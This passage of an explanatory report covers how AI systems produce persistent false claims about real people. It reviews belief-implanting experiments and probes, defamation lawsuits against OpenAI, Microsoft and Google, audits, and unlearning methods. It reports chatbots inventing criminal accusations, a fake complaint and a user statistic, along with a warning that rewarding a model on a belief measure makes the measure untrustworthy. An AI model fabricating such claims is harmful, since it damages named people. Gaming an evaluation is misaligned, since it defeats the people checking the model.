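| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
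|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training builds a character from a written description and then trains the model on its own descriptions of itself. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training on harmful examples. The emergent misalignment row is only a rough comparison because it uses different false statements, and its probe score covers only the statements about historical evil.

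The fine-tuned model took on its character's identity in 98.4 percent of answers, but the probe score hardly changed and the model rarely defended the claims. In this case, the probe seems to distinguish asserting a claim from holding it. The second row is less clear, because Open Character Training made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did but raised the probe score less than half as much.

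Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may track something related to truth, such as how coherent or likely a statement is. Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents truth, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

The two studies' results also differ on prompting. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting changed the model's internal representation of truth very little. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a standard probe mostly classified prompted claims as true and the real facts as false, although the models often dropped those claims when challenged. The results may differ because Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for the claim, while a character prompt asks the model to speak as someone who believes it. Either way, a probe for Tarrant's birthplace should run without a text about Lyon in the conversation.

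Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier to find any consistent difference between true and false statements, always testing it on a subject left out of its training. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but among claims implanted through synthetic documents, it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used words suggesting surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

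Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show why evaluators should be careful with any single measure. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat whatever appears in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false claims without citing the prompt in 86 percent of answers to simple questions, up from 9 percent. A search of its internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong" found no sign that it represented the claims as false. However, the model gave up the claims under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

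The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. The measured belief rate rose, but they warn that training a model to score higher on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. A developer who trained a chatbot to pass a test for stable false claims would have the same problem.

### A ladder of tests

Together, these experiments suggest five tests for the claim that Odile Tarrant was born in Lyon, from shallow to deep.

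| Test | What the evaluator does | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | Asks where Tarrant was born many times | "Lyon" was a one-off sampling error |
| Paraphrase | Asks in other words | The claim depends on one wording |
| Consequence | Asks which country's records would contain her birth certificate | The model repeats the claim without using it |
| Challenge | Disputes "Lyon" over several turns | The model holds the claim weakly, or gives way to users in general |
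| Internal probe | Compares the scores for Lyon, Leeds and other cities | The model may assert a claim that it represents as false |

A model can show no sign of the false claim on a shallow test but still act on it in a deeper one. Tian and Rizoiu's models sometimes identified a capital correctly when asked directly but made the wrong decision about it. Results can also conflict within one row. The model that Slocum and colleagues gave the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The evaluator should report the result of each test separately instead of combining them into one score.

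Each test also needs a comparison with a true fact about the same person. If the model abandons "Lyon" in 40 percent of challenged conversations and Tarrant's true occupation in 35 percent under the same pressure, the challenge has mostly measured the model's willingness to agree with users rather than its uncertainty about Lyon. Showing the model a web page is an especially poor challenge. Slocum and colleagues found that contradictory search results sharply reduced belief in implanted claims, but false search results shifted the original model's answers to a similar degree.

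For Tarrant, the first two tests matter most because they come closest to measuring what people read when they ask a model about her. The consequence test matters when someone uses a model to summarize her career or screen her for a job, because the false claim may influence the result without appearing in it.

### What implanted claims cannot show

The implants that work best are far stronger than most accidental errors. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents all supported the same story, and implanted claims usually began to take hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A false report about a private person might appear in only 50 articles, scattered through a much larger body of text that may also contain the truth. A test that misses a heavily implanted claim will probably miss weaker ones too, and even a test that finds every implant may miss many accidental claims.

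The implanting method also leaves traces. Models trained on synthetic documents sometimes brought up the implanted subject in loosely related conversations, though mixing web pages into the training data and marking the synthetic documents reduced this. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the claim. A detector that did well on such models might be responding to recent, narrow training. If so, it would fail on a claim the model learned in its original training.

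Most of the implanted claims also concern science, geography or public events. Plausible claims were easier to implant, and the ones that best resembled real knowledge were about events on which the model had no earlier information. A false birthplace for a private person may be similar, since the model often has no true one to override. False claims about little-known people would then be easy to implant, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

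Some accidental false claims don't come from a false document. A model may guess from an association, or confuse two people with the same name. An experiment that starts by writing false documents won't reproduce these claims. It also can't show how common stable false claims are, because the experimenter decides how many to implant.

An evaluator could invent several hundred people and train a model on documents about them, including between one and 1,000 false documents per person. Some people would also have accurate documents, and others would share a name. The evaluator could then measure how many false documents the model must be trained on before a test detects the claim, and how often the test wrongly flags a namesake's true birthplace as an implanted falsehood.

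## Reported cases and audits of deployed systems

Evidence about deployed systems comes mostly from lawsuits, data protection complaints and a few audits. It shows that these systems give users false claims about real people, sometimes for months. It rarely shows how often a system repeats a claim, because complainants keep the answers that contain the claim and seldom count the others.

The table lists the best-known cases. No court has yet made findings of fact in the last three. Wolf River Electric is a company and is included only for comparison.

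| Subject | System | False claim | Web search | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | ChatGPT, 2023 | Guilty in a bribery case he had helped expose | No | Hood dropped his planned suit in 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley | ChatGPT, 2023 | Accused of sexual harassment | No, but yes when Bing repeated it | No lawsuit known |
| Mark Walters | ChatGPT, 2023 | Accused of embezzlement | No | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
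| Martin Bernklau | Copilot, 2024 | Offender in cases he had reported on | Yes | Prosecutors declined to act |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | ChatGPT, 2024 | Killed two of his children | No | Privacy group noyb filed a complaint in March 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric | Google AI Overviews, 2024 | Sued by the state attorney general | Yes | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Robby Starbuck | Several Google products, 2023–25 | Various crimes | Unclear | Judge let the case proceed, July 2026 |
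| James Keene | Google AI Overviews, 2025–26 | Serving a life sentence | Yes | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

### Claims from a chatbot without web search

The Walters case has the most detailed record. On 3 May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and pasted only the web address. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access and at first replied that it couldn't open the link. After further requests, it falsely said the suit accused Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation.

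As Riehl kept asking questions, ChatGPT produced an invented paragraph from the complaint and then an entire invented complaint with the wrong case number, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. The false claim therefore appeared several times, but all within one conversation. Once the claim was in the chat, the model was continuing its own text, so the later answers provide almost no evidence of how often a new conversation would produce it.

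Riehl and Walters later tried to recreate the error, and OpenAI writes that there is no evidence ChatGPT ever made it again. This is one party's account, and how much it shows depends on how many times they tried. Five failed attempts would still be compatible with a repeat rate of up to 45 percent, and 15 with a rate of up to 18 percent. The most likely explanation is a one-off sampling error, though the choice of name may not have been random, because Walters has a semi-official role as a spokesman for the foundation and the model may have associated him with it.

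Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. According to the ABA Journal, she found that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice (knowing a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is). Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it. None of these grounds depended on how often ChatGPT would repeat the claim.

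The evidence of repetition is weaker for Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the guilty parties, the same kind of role error Copilot made about Bernklau. Hood heard about the false claim from members of the public, so more than one user had probably seen it, but nobody published a count.

The first known example of a false claim passing from one system to another involves Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT falsely named him in an answer about sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that does not exist. When the newspaper put the same question to chatbots in April 2023, ChatGPT declined to answer, but Microsoft's Bing repeated the claim. Bing's listed sources included an article in which Turley had described ChatGPT's error, so it could have taken the claim from there rather than generating it independently.

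Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT about himself in 2024. It falsely described him as having killed two of his children, and mixed this with correct details such as his home town. Noyb told the BBC that he had also entered his brother's name that day and received several different false stories, and acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer about him. The brother's name is an accidental name control, and the result suggests that the model was inventing stories about an unfamiliar family rather than repeating something it had learned about Holmen. ChatGPT later gained web search, and noyb reported that it no longer made the claim, though this could have happened without any change to the model's weights.

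### Claims from search summaries

Bernklau's case shows how hard it is to track a false claim over time when a chatbot searches the web. Bernklau said Microsoft promised a data protection official that it would delete the false content, but that the content returned after three days. Copilot later seemed to block his name. He also said the answers changed daily, sometimes hourly, over three months. A test on a single afternoon could therefore have found the claim in every answer or in none.

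Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence that most complainants lack, because its customers came across the false claim before it did. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers who had cancelled contracts told the company they had learned through Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The claim appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. The customers were searching for their own reasons, not trying to catch Google in an error, so several such reports suggest that the false claim was fairly common in answers to ordinary searches. The reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because customers who saw an accurate summary had no reason to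 mention it.

The company filed suit in March 2025. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but Reason (2026) reports that a federal judge found it had asked too late and sent the case back to Minnesota's courts.

Wolf River alleges in its complaint, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, that Google cited numerous sources, none of which contained the claim. The plaintiff in Murray v. Alphabet likewise alleges that false accusations against him appeared only in the AI Overview, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*. If these allegations are accurate, Google's system introduced the errors when it wrote the summaries, and correcting the web pages would not have prevented them.

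A search system can also produce a false claim by merging accurate pages about different people. In an interview for Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how Bing combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, and Jeffrey Battle, who was convicted of a terrorism offence, and so falsely attributed the conviction to the aerospace expert. Someone looking at an ordinary list of links might have noticed the different spellings and realized that the pages were about two people.

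The search terms can also affect how often a false claim appears. In 2026 a Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). An AI Overview had wrongly linked the publishers to scams when users searched for their names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. Because such a search works like a leading question, the false claim may appear often for users who accept the suggestion but rarely for those who type only the publisher's name, so an auditor should measure the two searches separately.

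### Starbuck's 22 outputs

Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over false statements by its AI products. Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Adams stresses that she is not endorsing them. Google did not argue that the statements were true.

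Her opinion lists 22 outputs dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Whether they show repetition depends on how narrowly one defines a claim. The false claim that Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 appears four times, on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August. Nine outputs falsely link him to sexual misconduct, but the number of accusers, the setting and the alleged acts vary. These count as nine instances of one claim if any accusation of sexual misconduct qualifies, but they show little repetition if the accusations must be identical. The varying details suggest invention, though the accusation itself may still be stable.

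Starbuck had previously sued Meta over a chatbot that made the same false claim about the Capitol, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That lawsuit was public several months before Google's outputs. Both companies' models might have learned the same association during training, or Google's system might have drawn on coverage of the Meta case, as Bing did with Turley's article. The list of outputs doesn't show whether each answer involved a web search, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

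The opinion also groups Bard, Gemini and other products as "Google AI". A repeat rate describes a single system, and four identical answers from one system mean something different from identical answers from four systems. Google has said that most of the allegations concern Bard, its earlier chatbot, and that it dealt with them in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. But Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, and all 22 outputs are dated later. Google also said that a creative user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading, which is hard to assess without the full conversations.

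Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a response saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. Adams accepted this as possible for the purposes of the motion, since little was known about what the system could do. The figure is Starbuck's largest but also his weakest. It is almost worthless as a measurement, because a chatbot can invent a statistic about its users as easily as a fact about Starbuck. Google's server logs might show the real number, and Starbuck could obtain them through discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence.

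### Keene's complaint: sixteen months of AI Overviews

Keene alleges that a single Google product, AI Overviews, displayed false claims about him over sixteen months. He went to prison and then worked as an FBI informant, and the television series *Black Bird* tells his story. He sued Google in Illinois in 2025 and amended his complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes the amended complaint. The statements below are allegations, and Google had not yet responded to them when that summary was published.

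| Date | What Keene alleges Google's AI Overviews stated |
|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | He is serving a life sentence without parole, and later that this is for three murders |
| 15 June 2026 | He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a successful drug and gun dealer |
| 27 September 2026 | He was a drug-dealing "kingpin" |
| 28 September 2026 | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

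Keene is not serving a life sentence. He says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after another statement on 27 June. According to the complaint, Google apologized privately and attributed the statements to an unknown error by its AI. If the dates are right, the false claim about a life sentence reappeared more than a year after his first notice.

The claim probably comes from confusing Keene with another man. *Black Bird* is about Keene's attempt to get a confession in prison from a suspected serial killer, who is serving a life sentence in Butner. Articles about the series mention the two men together, often in the same sentence, so a system that summarizes them could easily attribute the suspect's life sentence to Keene. Of the errors in these lawsuits, this one is the most likely to recur, since every new article about the series repeats the association. The confusion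 would also explain the AI Overview's alleged reference to Wikipedia in May 2025. Keene says that the Wikipedia article did not contain the claim, which would mean that the system misread an accurate page.

The later statements differ in that they add weapons to a real drug case, rather than giving Keene somebody else's life sentence. He denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin, but he did go to prison, and "kingpin" is partly a judgement. The sixteen months from May 2025 to September 2026 therefore cover a series of related false claims, while the life-sentence claim alone spans just over twelve months on the dates alleged.

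Even for that claim, the summary of the complaint includes no statements from between 27 June 2025 and 15 June 2026. AI Overviews might have shown the life sentence all year without anyone saving it. Or Google might have fixed the error after Keene's complaints, and a new model or a change in the search results then brought it back. These possibilities call for different remedies, and a few screenshots from that period would have helped to distinguish them.

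The repeat rate is unknown for the same reason. Someone who searched for Keene twice a day from 24 May 2025 to 28 September 2026 would have made 984 searches. With a repeat rate of only 1 percent, that person would expect to see the claim about ten times, which is more than enough for a complaint. A system that showed the claim to everybody could produce the same handful of screenshots. Keene's lawyers name other people who they say saw the same or similar results, which is stronger evidence than more screenshots from Keene would be. It would be stronger still if the complaint gave what each of them typed and how many others looked and saw nothing wrong.

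Federal judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026. Google had argued that ordinary users would not read AI Overviews as statements of fact because of the attached disclaimers, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). The court found it disputed whether any disclaimer had appeared. Keene must still prove that the statements were false and, because the court treats him as a limited public figure, that Google acted with actual malice.

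### What a handful of lawsuits can show

These cases establish that deployed systems make serious false claims about real people and that readers see them. Some claims also seem to reach several people independently, as with Wolf River's customers and Keene's witnesses. In a headline in *Large Libel Models*, Reason's running series on these lawsuits, Volokh counted two suits filed in 2026 as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts. Nine lawsuits can't be a fair sample of what chatbots tell users about people, so they don't show how common such claims are.

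A case usually becomes public only if somebody searches for the name, notices the error, thinks it serious enough to pursue, and can pay a lawyer or interest a journalist. Reported cases are therefore more likely to involve accusations of crime than wrong birthplaces, and people with a public profile than private people. Walters, Starbuck and Keene all have an audience. Holmen, the only private person of the four, found the false claim himself, and his case drew wide attention. A private person may never learn of a false claim that a prospective employer reads.

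Selection can also make one-off errors look like a pattern. If a system answered 100 questions about each of a million people and made a serious false accusation in one answer in 100,000, purely at random, it would falsely accuse about 1,000 people. That could lead to years of lawsuits, even though the system had no stable false claims. But the expected number of people falsely accused more than once would be only about 0.5, and the accusations against the same person would usually differ.

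This is why a recurrence is much stronger evidence than a first appearance. But the calculation fails once a person who has found one false accusation starts looking for more. They, their friends and their lawyers may run hundreds of further searches, which makes a second find much less surprising. Correcting for this requires a record of all the searches.

### Audits by researchers and developers

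Audits can avoid some of these problems because the auditor decides whom to ask about before seeing the answers. In an informal test that comes close to an audit, the journalist Al-Sibai asked chatbots about the marriages of colleagues and friends (*If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*). ChatGPT repeatedly gave one writer the same false spouse under several wordings. The name came from a joke in the writer's social media profile, which the model had apparently misread. When the writer asked Gemini about herself, it wrongly called her single. If the false name came up in three independent answers, the lower bound on its repeat rate is only 0.37, but most of the legal complaints include fewer than three wordings.

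For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Sweden, sent the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to dozens of models through their developers' programming interfaces and checked every statement himself. His abstract gives the number of models as 29, but his full results list 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two errors, Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine.

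Each model answered once, at temperature zero where the interface allowed it, so the audit does not measure how often a model repeats a false claim. The comparison between models also favours short answers. GPT-5 Nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote one eight times as long and made at least ten.

The results are more useful for comparing wrong answers across models. Monperrus received his doctorate in 2008, but three models gave 2007 and two gave 2009. Three models also wrongly credited him with a grant from the European Research Council, but five models each invented a different name for his research group. Few years are close to the right one, so models will often agree on a wrong year by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the agreement about the grant, but the grant could be a default guess about successful European professors. Asking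 the same models about other researchers at his level would test that.

Monperrus also tested whether models could take over the checking. Given a list of the known errors, Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5 percent of them in the biographies, and nearly everything it flagged was a real match. GPT-4o mini found only 34 percent. This method can't find errors missing from the list, but that matters little for a complainant who already knows the false claim.

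Monperrus considers himself representative of average people because he isn't widely known. That seems doubtful, since a professor with many publications has a much longer public record than most people. His approach would be easy to extend, however. Several hundred volunteers of varying prominence could check their own biographies, with 15 answers from each model instead of one.

OpenAI has a larger test, PersonQA, which asks models for publicly available facts about people. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' testing, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33 percent for o3, 48 percent for o4-mini and 16 percent for the older o1. All three models are well behind the current ones. The rates are averages over many people and questions, so they don't show whether a model repeats the same wrong answer or gives a new one each time. OpenAI could find out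 by asking each question 15 times and counting matching errors.

The developers of the Swiss open model Apertus 1.5 tested it for defamation of private people before releasing it. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two risks they examined: the model might accept that a person was involved in a lawsuit that never took place, or it might write a biography that identifies a real private person but gets facts about their life wrong. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, with Serbian representing languages with less training text.

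The results varied greatly between languages and names. Apertus 1.5 refused the vast majority of requests, and when it did answer, it added disclaimers or wrote something that readers couldn't reasonably connect with a real person. It almost always rejected the claim about the nonexistent lawsuit, except in Serbian. The team saw room for improvement but decided not to block the release, because the model did better than other commonly used open models.

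A test of this kind belongs in every release process, but the report omits the number of names, prompts and answers, so readers can't calculate any bounds. "Almost always" might mean 19 of 20 or 990 of 1,000. Refusals also hide what the model would otherwise say. On a separate set of borderline requests, the finished 8-billion-parameter model refused 81.5 percent and the 70-billion-parameter model refused 67.6 percent, so much of their restraint about private people may be general caution. For risks such as weapons, Xu and colleagues also tested versions with the refusals removed. They list no such test for defamation, although anyone can download Apertus and alter it in the same way, which could bring back false claims that the refusals had hidden.

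### Why outsiders can't isolate the cause

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues repeatedly tested ordinary web products, which none of the audits above did, but they asked for lists of products, symptoms or places instead of facts about people. They collected 60,000 responses from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between 11 and 14 July 2026, without logging in. Two answers to the same question on the same site listed different items first 32 percent of the time. In 74 percent of the combinations of question, site and country, the first item changed at least once in 50 answers.

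These measurements concern agreement, not accuracy, but they are relevant to collecting evidence about a false claim. Answers differed more between sites than between repeated queries on one site. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put the same sport first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it. A false claim could similarly appear in all of one site's answers and none of another's, in which case an average across the three sites would not accurately describe any of them.

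The search queries and cited websites explained little of the variation between ChatGPT's answers. Even when two answers used the same query and cited the same websites, their lists scored only 0.82 on a scale of agreement where 1 means identical. The remaining differences could come from how the model wrote the answer, pages it read but didn't cite, the site sending requests to different models, or experiments by the provider. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not separate these causes even with 50 answers per question, and a complainant with one screenshot cannot either.

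Their answers showed no drift over the four days, which suggests that an auditor who works quickly can treat a product as roughly constant. That assumption is unreasonable over sixteen months, as in Keene's case, because the model, the index of web pages and the rules for showing an AI Overview may all have changed several times under the same product name.

### What to record

Complainants and auditors can, with little effort, keep much better records than were kept in most of these cases. If Odile Tarrant finds that a chatbot says she was born in Lyon, she or someone acting for her should keep the following.

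| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact words typed, any earlier messages, and any autocomplete suggestion | A leading question or an earlier answer can produce the claim |
| Date, time, country and language | Answers can change with each of them |
| Product, model name if shown, login status and memory settings | A repeat rate belongs to one system and setting |
| Whether the system searched, the sources it cited, and saved copies of those pages | They show whether a page was wrong or the system misread it |
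| Every complete answer, including correct ones and refusals | Without them there is no repeat rate |
| Answers about comparison names | They help to rule out a default guess |
| Proof of the true fact | An auditor can't confirm an error without it |
| Each notice to the provider, quoting the exact claim, and each reply | Later answers can then count as coming after notice |
| Other people who saw the claim, and what they typed | Independent sightings are stronger than repeated searches by one person |

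The number of attempts should be decided before testing begins. Three new conversations for each of the five neutral wordings from the minimal set would give 15 answers, which a person can collect in under an hour. Repeating these conversations on dates chosen in advance, such as the first of each month, would avoid the kind of gap that weakens Keene's timeline. A month in which "Lyon" never appears is as valuable to record as any other, because it helps date a fix or the error's return.

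If the product allows it, auditors should collect half of the answers with web search off, on the same day as the rest, to check whether retrieval is the source of the claim. An auditor with technical help can also question a dated model version through the developer's programming interface, as Monperrus did. If "Lyon" recurs there without search, the model itself tends to produce the claim. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the public product may use another version or add its own instructions.

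A second person should run the same questions from a different account and network. Both should keep the false claim out of anything they publish. Bing repeated the claim about Turley after retrieving his article about it, and a web page that lists screenshots of "Lyon" under Tarrant's name could become a source for another system.

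## Removing a false claim and measuring again

Once an evaluator has shown that a chatbot keeps naming Lyon as Odile Tarrant's birthplace, the developer can try to stop it in several ways. Any of them may reduce the repeat rate to zero, at least for the questions the developer tests, but they differ in what stays in the model and in what Tarrant loses.

| Correction | How it works | What stays in the model | Cost to Tarrant |
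|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Software stops answers that contain her name or the claim | Everything | A name filter also hides her work |
| Instruction to decline | Hidden text tells the model not to answer questions about her | Everything | Users get no true answers either |
| Unlearning | Further training makes the content less likely | Often enough for the content to return | True facts may go too, or a new false claim may appear |
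| Retraining | The developer trains a new model without the false documents | Associations from other documents | A long wait |
| Knowledge editing | The developer changes the weights that link her to Lyon | Related facts that still fit Lyon | Other facts about her may change |
| Change to retrieval | The system drops a wrong page or adds a right one | Everything | The claim can return when search is off |

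### Filters

In late 2024, ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever certain names came up, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, whom it had falsely accused. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a fixed filter that stopped the output before it reached the user. The filter didn't cover OpenAI's developer interface. An evaluator who asked about a blocked name on the website would therefore have found a repeat rate of zero, even if the model still repeated the false claim through the developer interface.

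The filter also affected other people who shared a blocked name. Hundreds or thousands of people are probably named David Mayer, one of the blocked names, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Ars Technica says ChatGPT would probably also fail on web pages that mention a blocked name. If so, ChatGPT could not have used a correction that someone with a blocked name published under that name.

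Copilot's block on Martin Bernklau's name had a similar drawback. Magnussen and Böhme point out that if a chatbot can't mention a journalist, readers and possible employers may no longer find his work.

A narrower filter would stop only answers that assert the false claim, but it would miss some. Suppose the model names Lyon in 90 percent of its answers and the filter catches 95 percent of those, without stopping any others. The claim then gets through in 4.5 percent of attempts. Another 10 percent of attempts pass because they don't name Lyon, so 14.5 percent pass in total. If the system generates a new answer each time the filter stops one, users would read the claim in 31 percent of the answers they receive.

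### Declining and unlearning

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the standard benchmark for unlearning on real people, tests methods for removing what models have learned about 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. It has 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which use techniques such as role play or another language to draw out the same content. It also tests neighbouring facts that the model should keep. A model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

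The table gives average results for Llama 3 8B over 100 people, each removed separately. The scores measure how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer. A good method lowers the first three and leaves the last one high.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
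| Training to answer "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the chosen text less likely, and NPO is a modified version of it. DPO trains the model to prefer invented descriptions of the person over its usual ones.

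The instruction worked best on Llama 3, but it also lowered the score on neighbouring facts by more than a third. It depends on the model following it, and on the smaller Phi-3 Mini it lowered the overall score only from 51.8 to 36.0. Training the model to say "I do not know" worked well for questions but hardly at all for sentences with a blank, presumably because the training consisted of questions. An evaluation that used only questions would therefore have missed most of the information that remained.

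A low score also doesn't show whether the model declines to answer or gives a different wrong answer. Jin and colleagues found that the instruction and the "I do not know" training usually made the model decline, while gradient ascent, NPO and DPO pushed it towards a different wrong answer. With a false claim about a person, the model might replace Lyon with Paris. DPO also cut the model's score on general trivia from 53.5 to 25.8, which is unsurprising because the method rewards made-up answers.

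RWKU removes all the true facts about very famous people, whereas Tarrant wants one false claim removed and the rest of her record left intact. Magnussen and Böhme object that unlearning deletes or suppresses personal data without supplying the correct data. They expect unlearning to help most with invented facts, wrong places and outdated information. Role errors are harder, because the model has to keep the link between a court reporter and his cases while changing the role it gives him in them.

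The choice of text to unlearn matters too. Gradient ascent on descriptions that Llama 3 wrote itself removed about as much as gradient ascent on Wikipedia passages, but preserved neighbouring facts better (79.0 against 68.1). *Confess What You Know* (2026) traces unlearning failures to a mismatch between the text a developer removes and what the model has retained. A developer correcting the claim about Tarrant should therefore start from the model's own answers about her, collected by wording the questions in many ways.

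### What newer tests have added

Recent studies still use RWKU but rely less on its scores. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) keeps the word-overlap scores mainly for comparison with older work and relies on a language model to judge answers. The models trained in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) ranged from giving broad answers with little of the removed content to refusing nearly every question, and RWKU scores fell at both ends of that range. A lower score therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost one fact or stopped answering.

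Unlearning can also still damage knowledge the model should keep. In *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), one established method got a perfect score for forgetting 20 people on Llama 3.1 8B, but scored 0.25 out of 1 for retaining what it should have kept. The study's own framework raised the retention score to 0.69. Averaged over the methods it was applied to, the framework lowered the forgetting score from 0.85 to 0.81, which looks like a good trade.

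The way a model generates its answer can also hide content that remains after removal. *R-TOFU* (2025) tested models that reason before answering. One model trained to say "I don't know" seemed to have forgotten all the targeted content when it reasoned as usual, but much of it came back when the researchers shortened or skipped the reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that removed facts can reappear in answers to questions that take several steps.

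The study closest to a repeat rate is by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*. They took 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers contains the removed fact. If c of n answers contain it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 4 of 200 answers about Tarrant name Lyon, the chance that at least one of ten users sees the claim is about 19 percent.

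The table shows their results for TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Researchers train a model on facts about these authors, then try to remove some of those facts.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the removed facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

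Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Accepting that conclusion uncritically is risky, because the retrained model in the last row never saw the removed facts and still matched them 62.2 percent of the time within 128 answers. Those matches must come from lucky guesses, related facts in the remaining data or mistakes by the automatic checker. NPO's higher scores are evidence that it still remembers some of the removed facts. BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model at every number of answers, so its 55.2 percent is not evidence that it remembers any of them.

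For a person, though, the retrained model is too lenient a standard. Tarrant has no reason to care whether "Lyon" comes from a memory or a guess. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, comes much closer to what she needs. It samples many answers during unlearning and adds those that still contain the fact to the text to remove.

Match rates also differ between questions, which the averages don't show. If every question had BLUR-NPO's average rate of 10.9 percent, almost all would produce at least one match in 128 answers. Only 55.2 percent did, so the matches must be concentrated in some of the questions.

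### What retraining can and can't do

Retraining a model without the documents that contain the false claim is the cleanest way to remove their influence, but a developer is unlikely to retrain a large model for one person. The documents are also hard to find, because a claim may come from many of them.

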